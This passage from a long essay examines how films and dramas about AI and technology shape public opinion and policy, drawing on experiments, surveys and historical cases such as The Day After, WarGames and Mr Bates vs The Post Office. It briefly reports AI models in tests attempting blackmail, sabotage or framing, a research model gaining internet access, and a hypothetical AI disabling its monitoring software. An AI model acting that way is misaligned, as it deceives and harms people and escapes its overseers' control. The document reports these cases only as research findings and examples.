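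Dystopian fiction can also change people's moral judgements without changing the attitudes it is expected to change. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) describes three experiments in which dystopian stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, particularly violence, but did not reduce their trust in politics or their belief that they could influence it. A researcher who asked the audience of *Artificial* only whether they trusted AI companies could miss a similar change in moral judgement.

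### Headlines about extinction

Emily Bender, who appears in *The AI Doc* and *Ghost in the Machine*, has argued that talk of the end of humanity distracts from harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three online experiments between February and June 2024. They recruited 10,800 people, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States.

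Each participant read either five headlines with their opening lines or none. Depending on the group, the headlines were about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, about present harms such as biased decisions and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they differed between groups in topic but not in writing quality.

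The headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently lower concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which suggests the headlines distracted them from those harms. In the third, larger experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

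Hoes and Gilardi had also registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At the usual threshold, about three or four of those would look significant by chance even if headlines had no effect. After the researchers corrected for this, the apparent distraction effect in the second experiment narrowly missed significance.

So people can apparently worry about extinction and biased software at the same time. In the third experiment, every group rated present harms as more likely than existential ones. But the researchers measured opinions right after people had read a few lines of text. A two-hour film might have a much larger effect, or its effect might fade within days.

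The experiments also can't settle whether institutions are distracted. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, points out that distraction could still affect funding, regulators' attention and whose expertise counts. A viewer can worry about two things at once, but a legislature with one afternoon for AI or a documentary-maker with 104 minutes has to choose.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have not produced sustained public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and cannot see where they fit into the story. In their tests, messages about nearer harms worked better, including lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. Daniel Roher may have partly overcome this problem in *The AI Doc* by asking everyone whether he should have a child, which makes the danger personal. But a message that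 mobilises people, which would satisfy a campaigner, does not necessarily inform them.

### Does it matter if a script says that the machine "thinks"?

Film-makers and critics often describe AI in human terms. One reviewer of *The AI Doc* wrote that a model had blackmailed an executive because it "feared" replacement. Researchers call such language anthropomorphic, and many expect it to mislead people about what AI systems can do.

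*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment conducted with Americans between January and May 2026. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of excerpts from three published articles. Some read about language models such as ChatGPT, and others about the systems that recommend films and products. The researchers prepared two versions of each set of excerpts. Where one version of an article said that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", the other said "the mechanisms behind them".

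After excluding people who did badly on a reading test, the researchers had 718 participants for this comparison. They used Bayes factors, which express how many times better the data fit one hypothesis than another. On 12 of 13 measures, the data favoured the hypothesis that the wording made no difference. The evidence was inconclusive on the remaining measure, whether AI would match human teachers.

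Another 97 people read excerpts about catastrophic dangers from AI. Their view of AI's effect on society became much more negative, and the data were about 147,000 times more likely if opinion had shifted than if it had not. They also became less confident that testing could make AI safe, and for this change the same ratio was 37. This drop is less certain because the researchers asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, and everyone answered them in the same order, so some of the drop could come from the questions.

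After reading pages about catastrophe, people became gloomier about AI in general, as Marta did. The evidence was inconclusive on whether they also became more likely to agree that humans could lose control of AI, which is the danger the warnings are mostly about.

For a scriptwriter, this suggests that what happens in a scene matters more than whether a character says the model "wants" something. But Hou and colleagues tested explanatory articles, and an actor's voice or a friendly face might influence audiences more than a verb does. They also leave open the possibility that years of such language have an effect that would not appear in one session, as cultivation theory would predict.

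Only one of the four experiments in the table used a film. That experiment had by far the smallest sample and was the only one with a follow-up.

| Experiment | What people saw | Sample | Result | Last measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appel and colleagues | A robot film or a control film | 56 students | Clearer idea of robots, by 1 point out of 5; no detectable change in willingness to use them | About 16 days |
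| Young and Carpenter | Different wording, or a reminder of science fiction | 1,000 Americans | No significant effect of either alone on views of autonomous weapons | Same survey |
| Hoes and Gilardi | Five headlines, or none | 10,800 Americans and Britons | Catastrophe seemed more possible, by 0.25 to 0.28 points out of 5; no consistent loss of concern about present harms | Same session |
| Hou and colleagues, wording | Articles with or without human terms | 718 Americans | Little or no effect | Same session |
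| Hou and colleagues, danger | Articles about catastrophe | 97 Americans | More negative about AI's effect on society | Same session |

### What science fiction viewers think about AI

Surveys can cover years of viewing, which laboratory experiments cannot. The most careful survey was conducted in 2020, before ChatGPT was released. For *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) questioned a representative sample of 1,936 Americans that March and 1,205 of them again in the autumn. When asked for the first thing that came to mind about AI, 11 percent of respondents mentioned science fiction, most often *The Terminator*.

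People were thinking about science fiction, but those who watched it often were neither more nor less in favour of AI in March than other people, and their opinions did not change differently by the autumn. People who followed technology news almost every day, however, became more favourable than people who seldom did, by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale. News coverage at the time was mostly positive.

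Brewer and colleagues found that among people who regularly followed technology news, science fiction fans were more favourable to AI than people who didn't watch the genre. But fans who often talked about technology with friends and family scored 1.77 out of 4 for support of AI, compared with 2.65 for fans who never did. The researchers suggest that frightening films make better conversation than reassuring ones.

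These combinations explained less than one percent of the differences between people, so they may be unimportant. If the pattern is real, though, viewers' conversations afterwards could matter as much as the film. The Center for Humane Technology seems to be counting on this in its campaign for group viewings of *The AI Doc*.

Surveys link science fiction to fear of some technologies and support for others. Pintér describes a 2015 survey of 1,541 Americans by Yuhua Liang and Seungcheol Austin Lee, in which people who watched more science fiction were more afraid of robots and AI, even after the researchers allowed for age, education and similar traits. In an online survey of 1,015 Americans in February 2024, frequent viewers were more in favour of developing technology to upload human minds to computers. People who became most absorbed in science fiction were also more in favour of making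 other planets habitable.

Science fiction is probably too broad a category to have a single effect. Someone who watches it every night might be watching *Star Trek* or *Black Mirror*, and would give the same survey answer either way. "Films about AI leaders" would be nearly as vague, since it would cover both *The Thinking Game*, which portrays its subject admiringly, and *Artificial*, which does not.

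Whether viewers find a portrayal realistic may matter more than how much they watch. Nader, Toprac and colleagues (2022) surveyed 1,222 Americans in spring 2020 for *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*. People who got their information about AI from entertainment were no more likely than others to believe that AI could take over the world. Of those who thought entertainment portrayed AI realistically, 24 percent believed a takeover was possible, compared with 19 percent of those who thought the portrayals were unrealistic.

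People who found film portrayals of AI realistic were slightly more likely to believe in a spectacular danger from AI, but they were also much more optimistic about its future. They were less likely to believe that AI could do ordinary harm by replacing jobs or carrying out surveillance, even though it was already doing both.

In a 2020 survey, 35 percent of respondents called *The Terminator*'s portrayal of AI realistic, and 57 percent called *Black Mirror*'s realistic. Viewers would probably find *Artificial*, a docudrama that uses real names and a real company, more realistic than either. If believing a portrayal is realistic does strengthen its influence, *Artificial* could have more effect than films with far more frightening machines, but nobody has tested this.

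### Why viewers may differ from non-viewers

If a 2027 poll found that people who saw *Artificial* were much more worried about AI than people who did not, the film might not be the cause, because people who were already worried may have been more interested in seeing it. For example, if 400 of 1,000 adults are already very worried, and half of them see the film along with a fifth of the others, the audience will contain 200 very worried people and 120 others. Then 63 percent of viewers will be very worried, compared with 29 percent of people who stayed at home, even if the film changed nobody's mind. A reader could wrongly conclude from these figures that the film doubled the share of people who are very worried.

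A third factor can also influence both what people watch and what they think of AI. Young people, for example, watch more of some kinds of film and use AI more, and using AI affects what they think of it. Researchers can adjust for age, education and other factors they have measured, but not for those they haven't, such as whether a relative lost a job to a chatbot.

Brewer and colleagues questioned the same people twice and compared their viewing in March with changes in their opinions by the autumn, so they could be sure that the viewing came before the change. But people who like science fiction might change their minds for other reasons, for example because they notice different news, and the researchers called for experiments.

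Questioning people only after they watch a film doesn't show whether the film changed their beliefs. Pintér describes a study in which 128 engineering students watched science fiction films, read an article about humans and robots, and then answered questions. Seventy-seven percent thought that machines would fundamentally transform the world by 2030. Pintér points out that nobody had asked the students what they thought beforehand, so the films may not have influenced their answers.

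Comparing viewers with non-viewers can also hide a film's effect, because people pick up ideas from famous films without seeing them. *Envisioning AI futures* (Vicsek and Pinter, 2026) quotes a Hungarian student who said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." If *Artificial* gives people a new way of talking about AI executives, some people who never see it will talk that way too.

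### Disasters are easier to imagine

That student was one of 60 undergraduates in Budapest whom Vicsek and Pinter interviewed, half of them in 2021–22 and half in 2024–25. None studied science or engineering. The researchers asked each of them to imagine a very bad future with AI and robots, and a very good one, however unlikely. Later they asked what the students really expected.

The students described bad futures easily and often named a film. One answered, "Like the Matrix!" Their descriptions of good futures tended to be short and general, such as better healthcare, or a life much like the present with machines doing more of the housework. The researchers call this difference an "imagination gap". Fifty of the 60 students mentioned science fiction without prompting, including seven of the eight who said it had not influenced them.

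Most participants did not believe the disasters in the films would happen, or put them 100 to 200 years away. They typically thought the films contained some truth but greatly exaggerated it. A few had even become more positive about AI because they found the films so negative. Vicsek and Pinter conclude that people may dismiss a real danger because it sounds like the plot of a film. For example, someone who has seen *The Terminator* may find Geoffrey Hinton's warnings about losing control of AI clichéd.

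The new films about AI leaders could help with this because they are set in offices and courtrooms and have no robots. They won't do much to close the other half of the gap. *The Thinking Game* gives viewers a hopeful story about proteins, but neither *Doomers* nor *Artificial* gives them a picture of AI going well that they could describe to a friend.

Interviews with sixty students in one city cannot show how common these habits are or prove that films caused them. Disasters may be easier to describe, whatever people have watched. Films may compete with direct experience of AI. By 2024, many students had used ChatGPT or an image generator, and in the second set of interviews they drew more on that experience and less on science fiction. Robert Pintér, the co-author, concludes in his Hungarian review that science fiction's effect on the public is complex and depends heavily on context, and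 the experiments and surveys support this.

### Polls on AI and on the people who run it

Many Americans were worried about AI before most of these films reached them. In June 2025, the Pew Research Center found that 50 percent of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37 percent in 2021. Only 10 percent were more excited than concerned in 2025.

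The public is also more worried about AI than experts are. For *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) asked 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts to rate short scenarios, such as AI creating many jobs or AI regarding humans as a threat. The experts saw lower risks and greater benefits than the public did, and they thought the scenarios were more likely to happen. A film that raises worry therefore moves viewers further from the average academic expert's view, but not necessarily further from the truth, because experts may have professional reasons for optimism and they disagree among themselves.

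Support for rules was even higher. In spring 2025, Gallup found that 80 percent of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. A film could do little to raise general support that is already this high, so researchers would learn more by asking about a specific measure with a clear drawback, such as compulsory outside testing that delays new products by three months.

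Polls on named leaders are harder to interpret. Early in 2025, Pew found that 54 percent of Americans had an unfavourable view of Elon Musk and 42 percent a favourable one. For Mark Zuckerberg, the figures were 67 and 25 percent. Both men control large AI developers, but Musk was then cutting government jobs for President Trump, and most people know Zuckerberg for Facebook. The ratings are therefore weak evidence of whether people trust these men with AI.

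Altman is known mainly for AI, so his ratings would be easier to connect with AI if enough people have heard of him. The Oakland jury pool knew him less well than Musk, although people there live close to OpenAI's headquarters and would be more likely than most to have heard of its chief executive. The pool is not a national sample. A film has much more room to form opinions of Altman than of Musk, because nearly everyone has already judged Musk.

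A favourable view is also different from trust. Someone can enjoy Andrew Garfield's performance and like Altman a little more because of it, but trust him less. A useful poll would ask whether people expect Altman to tell the truth about a failed safety test.

### Autumn 2026

Pollsters may well find that worry about AI rose in late 2026, but they could not attribute the rise to a film because too much else happened at the same time.

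In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort to pace automated AI development. Jacob Coxon, the former Anthropic researcher, gave his public warning in early September. Dario Amodei called for a slowdown that month, and Altman, Demis Hassabis and Musk supported him. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

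*Ghost in the Machine* reached American television and *The AI Doc* reached Netflix between the release of the trailer for *Artificial* in early September and the film's premiere in early October. A person who became worried about AI that autumn might have seen all of this or none of it, and many people could not say what had changed their mind.

The events also affected each other. Journalists had more reason to write about *Artificial* because AI companies were in the news, and some viewers probably chose *The AI Doc* on Netflix because they had just read about OpenAI's pause. In that case, worry led people to watch the film.

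Comparing countries could partly solve this problem. The Netflix deal for *The AI Doc* covers the United States, so researchers could compare changes in American opinion with changes in a country where fewer people could watch the film. The warnings and pauses made news in both countries. But American coverage was surely heavier, since the companies are American, and researchers could easily mistake its effect for the film's.

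### A test with a real AI leader

None of the experiments described above showed people a portrayal of a real AI leader. They used a fictional robot, labels for weapons, headlines and articles. Their results are relevant to whether films can change beliefs about AI, but the experiments did not test what happens when the central character is someone like Sam Altman, whom viewers can look up afterwards.

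A direct test would randomly assign people to one of three films of the same length. Two would cover the same events at an AI company, one explaining them through the chief executive's character and the other through the cost of computing power, competition and the law. The third, a control, would be unrelated to AI but should be just as absorbing, as the control film in the *Robot and Frank* experiment was. Ideally, researchers would edit both AI films from the same interviews.

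The researchers would measure four outcomes on the day and again a month later:

- Awareness: can viewers name the chief executive and say what the company's board does?
- Factual understanding: can they explain in their own words why an AI system might act against its makers' wishes? The people marking the answers should not know who saw which film.
- Worry, on a scale from zero to ten.
- Support for a policy, such as compulsory outside testing, with its cost stated.

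They should also ask whether replacing the chief executive would solve the problem. Iyengar's work on television news suggests that the film about character would make more people say yes. They could also test a prediction from Marta's case, that the film about character should raise awareness and worry more, while the structural film should improve understanding more.

Such a test needs many participants because the effects are likely to be small. If researchers want to detect a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between two groups, and worry scores have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, they are looking for a difference of a quarter of a point. A shift of that size would move an average person from the middle of the control group to above about 54 percent of it.

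By convention, researchers accept a 5 percent risk of announcing an effect that does not exist, which puts the number 1.96 into the calculation. They also want 80 percent power, meaning that they would detect a real effect of this size four times out of five, which contributes 0.84. The number of people needed in each group is then:

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.1² ≈ 1,570

The formula includes a 2 because both groups' averages are uncertain. Three groups would require about 4,710 people in total. Detecting an effect half as large would require four times as many, because the formula divides by the square of the effect.

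Some participants will not come back after a month. If a fifth drop out, the researchers have to start with about 1,960 per group, or nearly 5,900 in all. Testing four outcomes also raises the risk of at least one false positive. A simple correction is to divide the accepted 5 percent risk by four for each test, which raises the number needed to about 2,230 per group before any allowance for dropouts. Asking the same questions before the film would reduce the number needed, because each person's earlier answer accounts for much of the later one, but it might alert people to what the researchers are looking for.

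A large experiment using a full-length film would be expensive but feasible. Hoes and Gilardi recruited 4,800 people for a single experiment, although their participants only had to read five headlines. A 30-minute version would cost less and fewer participants would drop out, but it would be less like watching a film at the cinema. Paid participants may also respond differently from people who chose to see the film.

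The same formula shows that an ordinary opinion poll could reveal little about the effect of *Artificial*. If 5 percent of American adults see it and it moves each of them by 0.1 standard deviations, the national average moves by 0.005 standard deviations. To detect that reliably, even if there were no other news about AI, a pollster would have to question about 628,000 people before the release and another 628,000 afterwards.

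## Earlier films and dramas whose effects can be traced

ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war, on 20 November 1983. It follows a doctor, a farming family and their neighbours in Kansas and Missouri through a nuclear attack, and most of them are dead or dying by the end. The film reached more than a third of all Americans that evening, which gave researchers a much better chance of detecting its effects than they would have with a film that reaches 5 percent of adults and barely registers in a national poll.

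Overpeck (2012), in *Remember! It's Only a Movie!*, puts the audience for *The Day After* at about 100 million. The film was on in about 38.5 million homes, 46 percent of those with a television, so his figure would mean 2.6 viewers in each. That is close to the average household size at the time, which counts even babies. Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, give a more cautious figure of over 80 million.

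Activists who wanted both superpowers to freeze their nuclear arsenals expected large numbers of recruits. They held viewing parties with discussion guides, much as the Center for Humane Technology has since done for *The AI Doc*. Supporters of nuclear deterrence feared that the public would panic. Some doctors kept the next day free of appointments, but the hotlines for distressed viewers received few calls.

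### What changed after The Day After, and what did not

Crossen and colleagues telephoned random samples of Americans before and after the film on the evening of the broadcast. Views on nuclear war and weapons hardly changed. The researchers also looked at messages to the White House, Congress, ABC and antinuclear groups, and found no new movement. The one change that surprised them was that people rallied behind President Reagan. Overpeck cites a George Washington University poll, probably from the same study, in which support for a nuclear freeze stayed the same.

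Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed households two weeks before the film was broadcast and again afterwards. In the second survey, people thought about nuclear war more. They thought they were less likely to survive one, were less keen to survive it, and felt less able to help prevent it. Yet they were more likely to say they would act against nuclear weapons, especially if they had watched the film.

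The two studies are compatible. The film seems to have raised awareness and worry without changing support for a policy. It may also have improved understanding of the chances of surviving a nuclear war. Lower estimates of survival were probably more accurate than the view of a Defense Department official, who had said that people could survive in covered holes in the ground "if there are enough shovels to go around".

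Many of the changes that Schofield and Pavelchak found also appeared among people who had not watched the film. They attribute these changes to the publicity around it, but other events could have contributed. Carl Sagan had published his warning of a "nuclear winter" three weeks before the broadcast, and Soviet negotiators walked out of arms talks in Geneva three days after it. Powell (2023), in *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter*, adds that the public's sense that nuclear war was imminent had peaked in 1982 and was already falling.

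Support for a nuclear freeze had little room to grow. By 1982, polls found that as many as eight in ten Americans favoured one, but just as many doubted that the Soviet Union would keep to it. The film did not address that doubt, so a horrified viewer could still want either fewer missiles or more. A television news programme interviewed one family from each side, and both came away more convinced of what they already believed.

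Reagan's officials also worked to control how people interpreted the film. Two days before the broadcast, Reagan called it "anti-nuke" propaganda in his diary and wrote, "we're going to take it over" (*Diary Entry*, 1983). His secretary of state, George Shultz, appeared on ABC straight after the film and said that preventing such a war was already American policy. This may help explain why Reagan benefited. The companies in *Artificial* could try the same approach by agreeing that AI is dangerous and presenting their own caution as the answer.

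### Whether it changed Reagan

Reagan had watched the film at Camp David on 10 October. In *The Day After*, Craig (2023) makes the strong claim that the film's effects and aftermath made the world safer, at least for a time, and links the film to what historians call "Reagan's Reversal" on the Soviet Union. The best evidence is Reagan's *Diary Entry* (1983) for 10 October, in which he called the film very effective and said that it "left me greatly depressed".

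But Reagan then wrote that the country had to do all it could to have a deterrent and make sure there was never a nuclear war, which was already his policy. Overpeck finds no immediate change in that policy, since Reagan still sent new missiles to Europe.

There are other explanations for Reagan's later, softer tone. On 18 November, the day he wrote about taking over the film, he attended a briefing on America's real plan for nuclear war and called it "a most sobering experience". He also told Shultz that the Soviets were so afraid of attack that somebody ought to reassure them. The film may well have made him more receptive, but it can't be credited with a treaty he signed four years later.

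### WarGames and the directive on computer security

In *WarGames*, a teenager looking for new computer games dials into a military computer and starts what he thinks is a game. The computer controls America's missiles and nearly starts a real war. Lawrence Lasker, who co-wrote the film, knew the Reagans through his parents and arranged a screening at Camp David, according to MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie 'WarGames' Inspired Ronald Reagan's Cybersecurity*. Reagan saw it on 4 June 1983, the day after it opened.

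The following Wednesday, at a White House meeting, Reagan described the plot and asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether such a thing could happen. A week later, Vessey told him the problem was much worse than Reagan thought. On 17 September 1984, Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145, a policy for protecting government communications and computers.

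This account comes mainly from the journalist Fred Kaplan's book *Dark Territory*. Kaplan writes that Reagan's question set off the memos, studies and meetings that led to the directive. New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* relies on his book, and Kaplan retells the story in Modern War Institute's *Fred Kaplan Discusses Cyber Warfare Secrecy*, so the three accounts amount to one source. Mark Weinberg, a press aide who was at Camp David, separately confirms that Reagan saw the film and later mentioned it to congressmen.

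Government papers from the time partly fit Kaplan's account. The CIA's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983) is an early draft of the directive with an official's cover note dated 7 September. According to the note, a member of the National Security Council's staff had set up a small group to rewrite a 1977 telecommunications directive. The group first met on 29 August, less than twelve weeks after Reagan's question. The official wrote that the new draft changed the directive's scope significantly by adding computers, as one would expect if the president had been asking about hackers.

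But the official didn't mention the film or Reagan's question, and there were other reasons to add computers. That summer, the FBI traced computer break-ins at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory and elsewhere to a group of young people in Milwaukee. The National Security Agency (NSA), which prepared the draft, also stood to gain power over other agencies' computers.

Computer security was nearly left out of the directive. In a February CIA note (1984), an official recalled that the agency's deputy director had got it removed, but he had just learned that the NSA had written a new draft containing everything the CIA had opposed. Reagan's question may have started the process, but bargaining between agencies decided the outcome.

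*WarGames* seems to have helped put computer security on the president's agenda, and it probably sped up a policy that specialists already wanted and might have got a few years later without the film. Congress soon limited the NSA's new role because members did not want a spy agency supervising civilian computers. The CIA's *Governing Procedures of the National Telecommunications and Information Systems Security Committee* contains the rules of the committee created by the directive, so MEL Magazine goes too far in writing that privacy concerns stopped the committee from ever forming.

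Kevin Bankston, a technology lawyer, told MEL Magazine that congressional committees watched clips from the film in 1984 while considering the first federal laws against hacking. This shows that legislators found it a useful illustration, but they did not get the idea for the laws from it, since a senator had introduced a computer crime bill as early as 1977.

The plot of *WarGames* relied on a mechanism that experts could check, an advantage few films about AI leaders share. The computer scientist Willis Ware, who had warned the Defense Department about intruders for years, advised the writers. He told them that officers sometimes left a way into their computers open so that they could work from home. With a specific mechanism to check, Vessey could bring back an answer in a week. If a president watched *Artificial* and asked whether AI could end the world, no general could settle the matter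 that quickly.

The film's other danger, a machine that controls nuclear weapons and cannot distinguish a game from a war, had much less visible effect. An air force general had told the writers that he liked their message about keeping people in charge of decisions about such weapons. The directive dealt with intruders, a problem for which the government had specialists and a draft policy.

Famous cases can also make films seem more influential than they are. Weinberg says the Reagans showed films at Camp David on Friday and Saturday nights, which would add up to hundreds over eight years. People remember only the one that came before a new policy. Weinberg denies that films changed Reagan's nuclear or Soviet policy and says Reagan watched them to be entertained. As a loyal aide, though, he has some reason to play down Hollywood's influence on the president.

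### Mission: Impossible and Joe Biden

Forty years later, President Biden also watched a film about a dangerous computer while at Camp David. In *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, an AI called the Entity sinks a submarine in the opening minutes. Biden saw the film before he signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, which required leading developers to share safety test results with the government and told officials to write standards for testing AI systems.

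The story comes from Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, who watched the film with Biden. Reed told Boak and O'Brien (2023), in *Biden signing new AI order requiring agencies and tech industry to quickly*, that if Biden had not been concerned already, "he saw plenty more to worry about". The remark was light, and Reed did not say that the film led to Biden's AI order or changed anything in it.

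Biden was already concerned. His Cabinet and his science advisers had each discussed AI at two meetings, and he had questioned technology executives and civil society groups. Reed said that Biden had also seen fake pictures of himself and his dog, and had learned that software could clone a voice from three seconds of speech. Boak and O'Brien link these fakes, not the film, to his decision to prioritize labels for AI-generated material. The evidence that *Dead Reckoning* affected the order is therefore very weak, and at most the film made an existing worry more vivid.

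Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. When a film or drama affects policy by worrying one official, the effect can disappear when that official leaves.

### The Social Dilemma and three men at a desk

The documentary *The Social Dilemma*, released on Netflix in September 2020, includes both interviews with former technology employees and acted scenes about a teenager called Ben. In a control room, three men, all played by Vincent Kartheiser, watch a model of Ben and decide what to show him on his phone. They represent engagement, growth and advertising. When Ben tries to stay off his phone, they tempt him back with news about his ex-girlfriend.

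A program called a recommendation algorithm, rather than a group of men, chooses what each user sees. For every available post, it estimates how likely the user is to like it, comment on it or keep watching. It multiplies each estimate by a weight the company has chosen, adds up the results and puts the post with the highest score first.

Suppose a like is worth 1 point and a comment 15. Ben has a 20 percent chance of liking a friend's holiday photograph and a 1 percent chance of commenting on it, so the photograph scores 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.35. He has only a 5 percent chance of liking an angry political post but a 4 percent chance of commenting on it, so that post scores 0.05 + 0.60 = 0.65. The program shows the angry post first, although nobody decided to make Ben angry and nothing in the calculation measures anger.

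The three men make it easier to understand that the system pursues goals other than Ben's and learns from what he does. But they also portray it as malicious and as understanding him in detail. A viewer could conclude that the solution is to put kinder people at the desk, even though the important decision was how many points to give a comment. The cause is structural, because the company makes that decision under pressure to sell advertising.

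Tristan Harris, who appears in both *The Social Dilemma* and *The AI Doc*, has said that 150 million people in 190 countries saw *The Social Dilemma*. He believes it did more than anything else to change public pressure on social media companies, according to Netflix Junkie's *The Next 'Social Dilemma'?* (2026). The number of countries reflects where Netflix was available. Netflix announced in 2020 that 38 million households had chosen to watch the film in its first four weeks, but at the time it counted any household that watched for at least two minutes. At two and a half viewers per household, that would be 95 million people. Later viewing could have brought the total to 150 million, but no public figure confirms it, and many of those people may not have finished the film.

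Harris's claim about policy is weaker. According to Netflix Junkie, he said that the film contributed to bans on social media for children under 16. Australia passed the first such national ban in November 2024, more than four years after the film came out. In between, Frances Haugen leaked Facebook's internal research on teenagers, and Jonathan Haidt published *The Anxious Generation*, a bestselling book about children and phones. Peter Malinauskas, the state premier who started the Australian push, says he acted after his wife read Haidt's book and told him to do something about it.

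Harris's claim that the film prepared the public for all this is plausible but unproven. Facebook took the film seriously enough to publish a rebuttal. But Harris is a campaigner who stars in the film, and in the remarks that Netflix Junkie reports, he cites no study comparing viewers with similar people who had not watched it.

### Mr Bates vs The Post Office

The clearest case of a drama changing policy comes from Britain. From 1999 the Post Office installed accounting software called Horizon in its branches. Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who run most branches, had to make up any shortfall that Horizon recorded. The software had faults. In 2015, a subpostmaster at Dalmellington in Scotland was recording a delivery of £8,000 in cash when the screen froze. The subpostmaster kept pressing Enter, and Horizon recorded the delivery four times, for a total of £32,000, so £24,000 seemed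 to be missing.

Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon. The Post Office itself prosecuted about 700 of them. Some people went to prison, many lost their homes or savings, and several killed themselves. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't, and subpostmasters had no access to the records that could have provided that evidence.

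Journalists exposed the problem long before the drama. *Computer Weekly* published the stories of seven subpostmasters in 2009, and *Private Eye* and the BBC followed. Alan Bates, who had lost his branch after refusing to accept Horizon's figures, led 555 people in a lawsuit. In December 2019 a High Court judge found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021. By the end of 2023 a public inquiry was taking evidence, but the courts had overturned fewer than 100 convictions in all.

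ITV showed *Mr Bates vs The Post Office* in four parts from 1 to 4 January 2024. Around nine million people soon watched the first episode. On 8 January the minister responsible for the Post Office told Parliament that watching it had made him more determined to get justice done quickly. Two days later the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, promised a law to clear the victims. The law took effect on 24 May and quashed the convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland all at once. Scotland passed its own version within weeks.

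The evidence of a causal effect is much stronger for this drama than for the other works. The facts had been public for years, but the government acted within days of the drama, and a minister mentioned it in Parliament. The inquiry was also keeping the scandal in the news and an election was due within a year, so the drama was not the only cause. Some kind of mass exoneration might have happened without it, but probably not by May.

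### Why a story about individuals worked

The victims were real, ordinary and easy to identify with. In one scene, Jo Hamilton, who ran a village shop and post office, follows the helpline's instructions and watches her shortfall double on the screen. Viewers don't need to understand the software to see that she is honest and the computer is wrong. Later, subpostmasters from around the country meet in a village hall, after the Post Office has let many of them believe they were the only ones in trouble. Their shared experience shows the audience that the problem lies in the institution rather than in a single branch.

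A judge had also ruled on the software before the drama aired, so the writer, Gwyneth Hughes, did not have to persuade viewers of a disputed theory, and the Post Office could not dismiss her account as fiction. Finally, a remedy was ready, because in December 2023 a board advising the government on compensation had recommended overturning all the convictions. Parliament could do that with one short law, and hardly any politicians opposed the aim, although some lawyers worried about Parliament overruling the courts.

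| Work | Identifiable victims | Established record | Remedy ready to adopt |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Day After* | None, because the war is imaginary | Strong on what nuclear weapons do, weak on how likely a war was | A freeze, which needed Soviet agreement |
| *WarGames* | None | Known to specialists in government | Yes, an NSA draft |
| *The Social Dilemma* | Some, though Ben is fictional | Disputed | None with wide support in 2020 |
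| *Mr Bates vs The Post Office* | Hundreds | A High Court judgment | Yes, a law to quash convictions |

Four cases are too few to prove which conditions matter, but *WarGames* suggests that a film doesn't need victims to have an effect if it reaches a powerful person whose staff already have a plan. A ready remedy seems more necessary. Even in the British case, Parliament remedied the injustice more readily than its causes. The new law did not change the presumption that computers work properly, which had helped to convict innocent people.

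Some kinds of AI risk meet the first condition. People have lost money to scams that used cloned voices, and others have found their faces in fake sexual images. A dramatist could portray these victims much as Hughes portrayed Hamilton. Nobody has yet died because an advanced AI system escaped human control, so the victims in a drama about that would have to be fictional, like the families in *The Day After*.

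Researchers have documented AI systems that pursue the wrong goal, such as the boat that circled its lagoon and the model that blackmailed a fictional engineer. These cases show that the problem exists, but not how likely a catastrophe is, and experts disagree about that. The record of Altman's dismissal doesn't settle the question either, because even a court ruling that he had deceived his directors would not decide anything about alignment.

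Remedies for AI risk are less ready to use than the remedy for the subpostmasters, which was to quash their convictions. A government could require outside testing of new models, but companies would object to the cost and to competing with foreign companies that did not have to comply. Britain could quash the convictions on its own, but an international limit on AI development would depend on what countries such as China did, so it is more like the nuclear freeze.

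The closest AI equivalent to the Post Office case would probably involve harm an institution has already done with software. In the Netherlands, for example, tax officials wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly by using a program that scored people for risk. Those parents were identifiable, a parliamentary inquiry had established what happened, and the government could pay them back. For loss of control, *WarGames* is a better model. A screenwriter could build the plot around one failure, such as an AI system switching off the software that monitors it, so that an official who saw the film could ask whether it was possible and have somebody test it.

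## What a story about individuals can and cannot explain about AI risk

Even a plot about one technical failure needs a person for the audience to follow, and in most recent plays and films about AI, that person is the head of a company. The main objection to this choice is that much of AI risk would remain if someone else had the job. This objection is strongest for alignment and more complicated for competition between companies.

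### A training failure without a villain

Viewers of *The AI Doc* learn that Claude tried to blackmail a man in a test, but not how Anthropic's researchers tried to fix this. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), published six weeks after the film opened, describes their work. The researchers tested Claude in invented situations that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. The version they started with did so 22 percent of the time on average.

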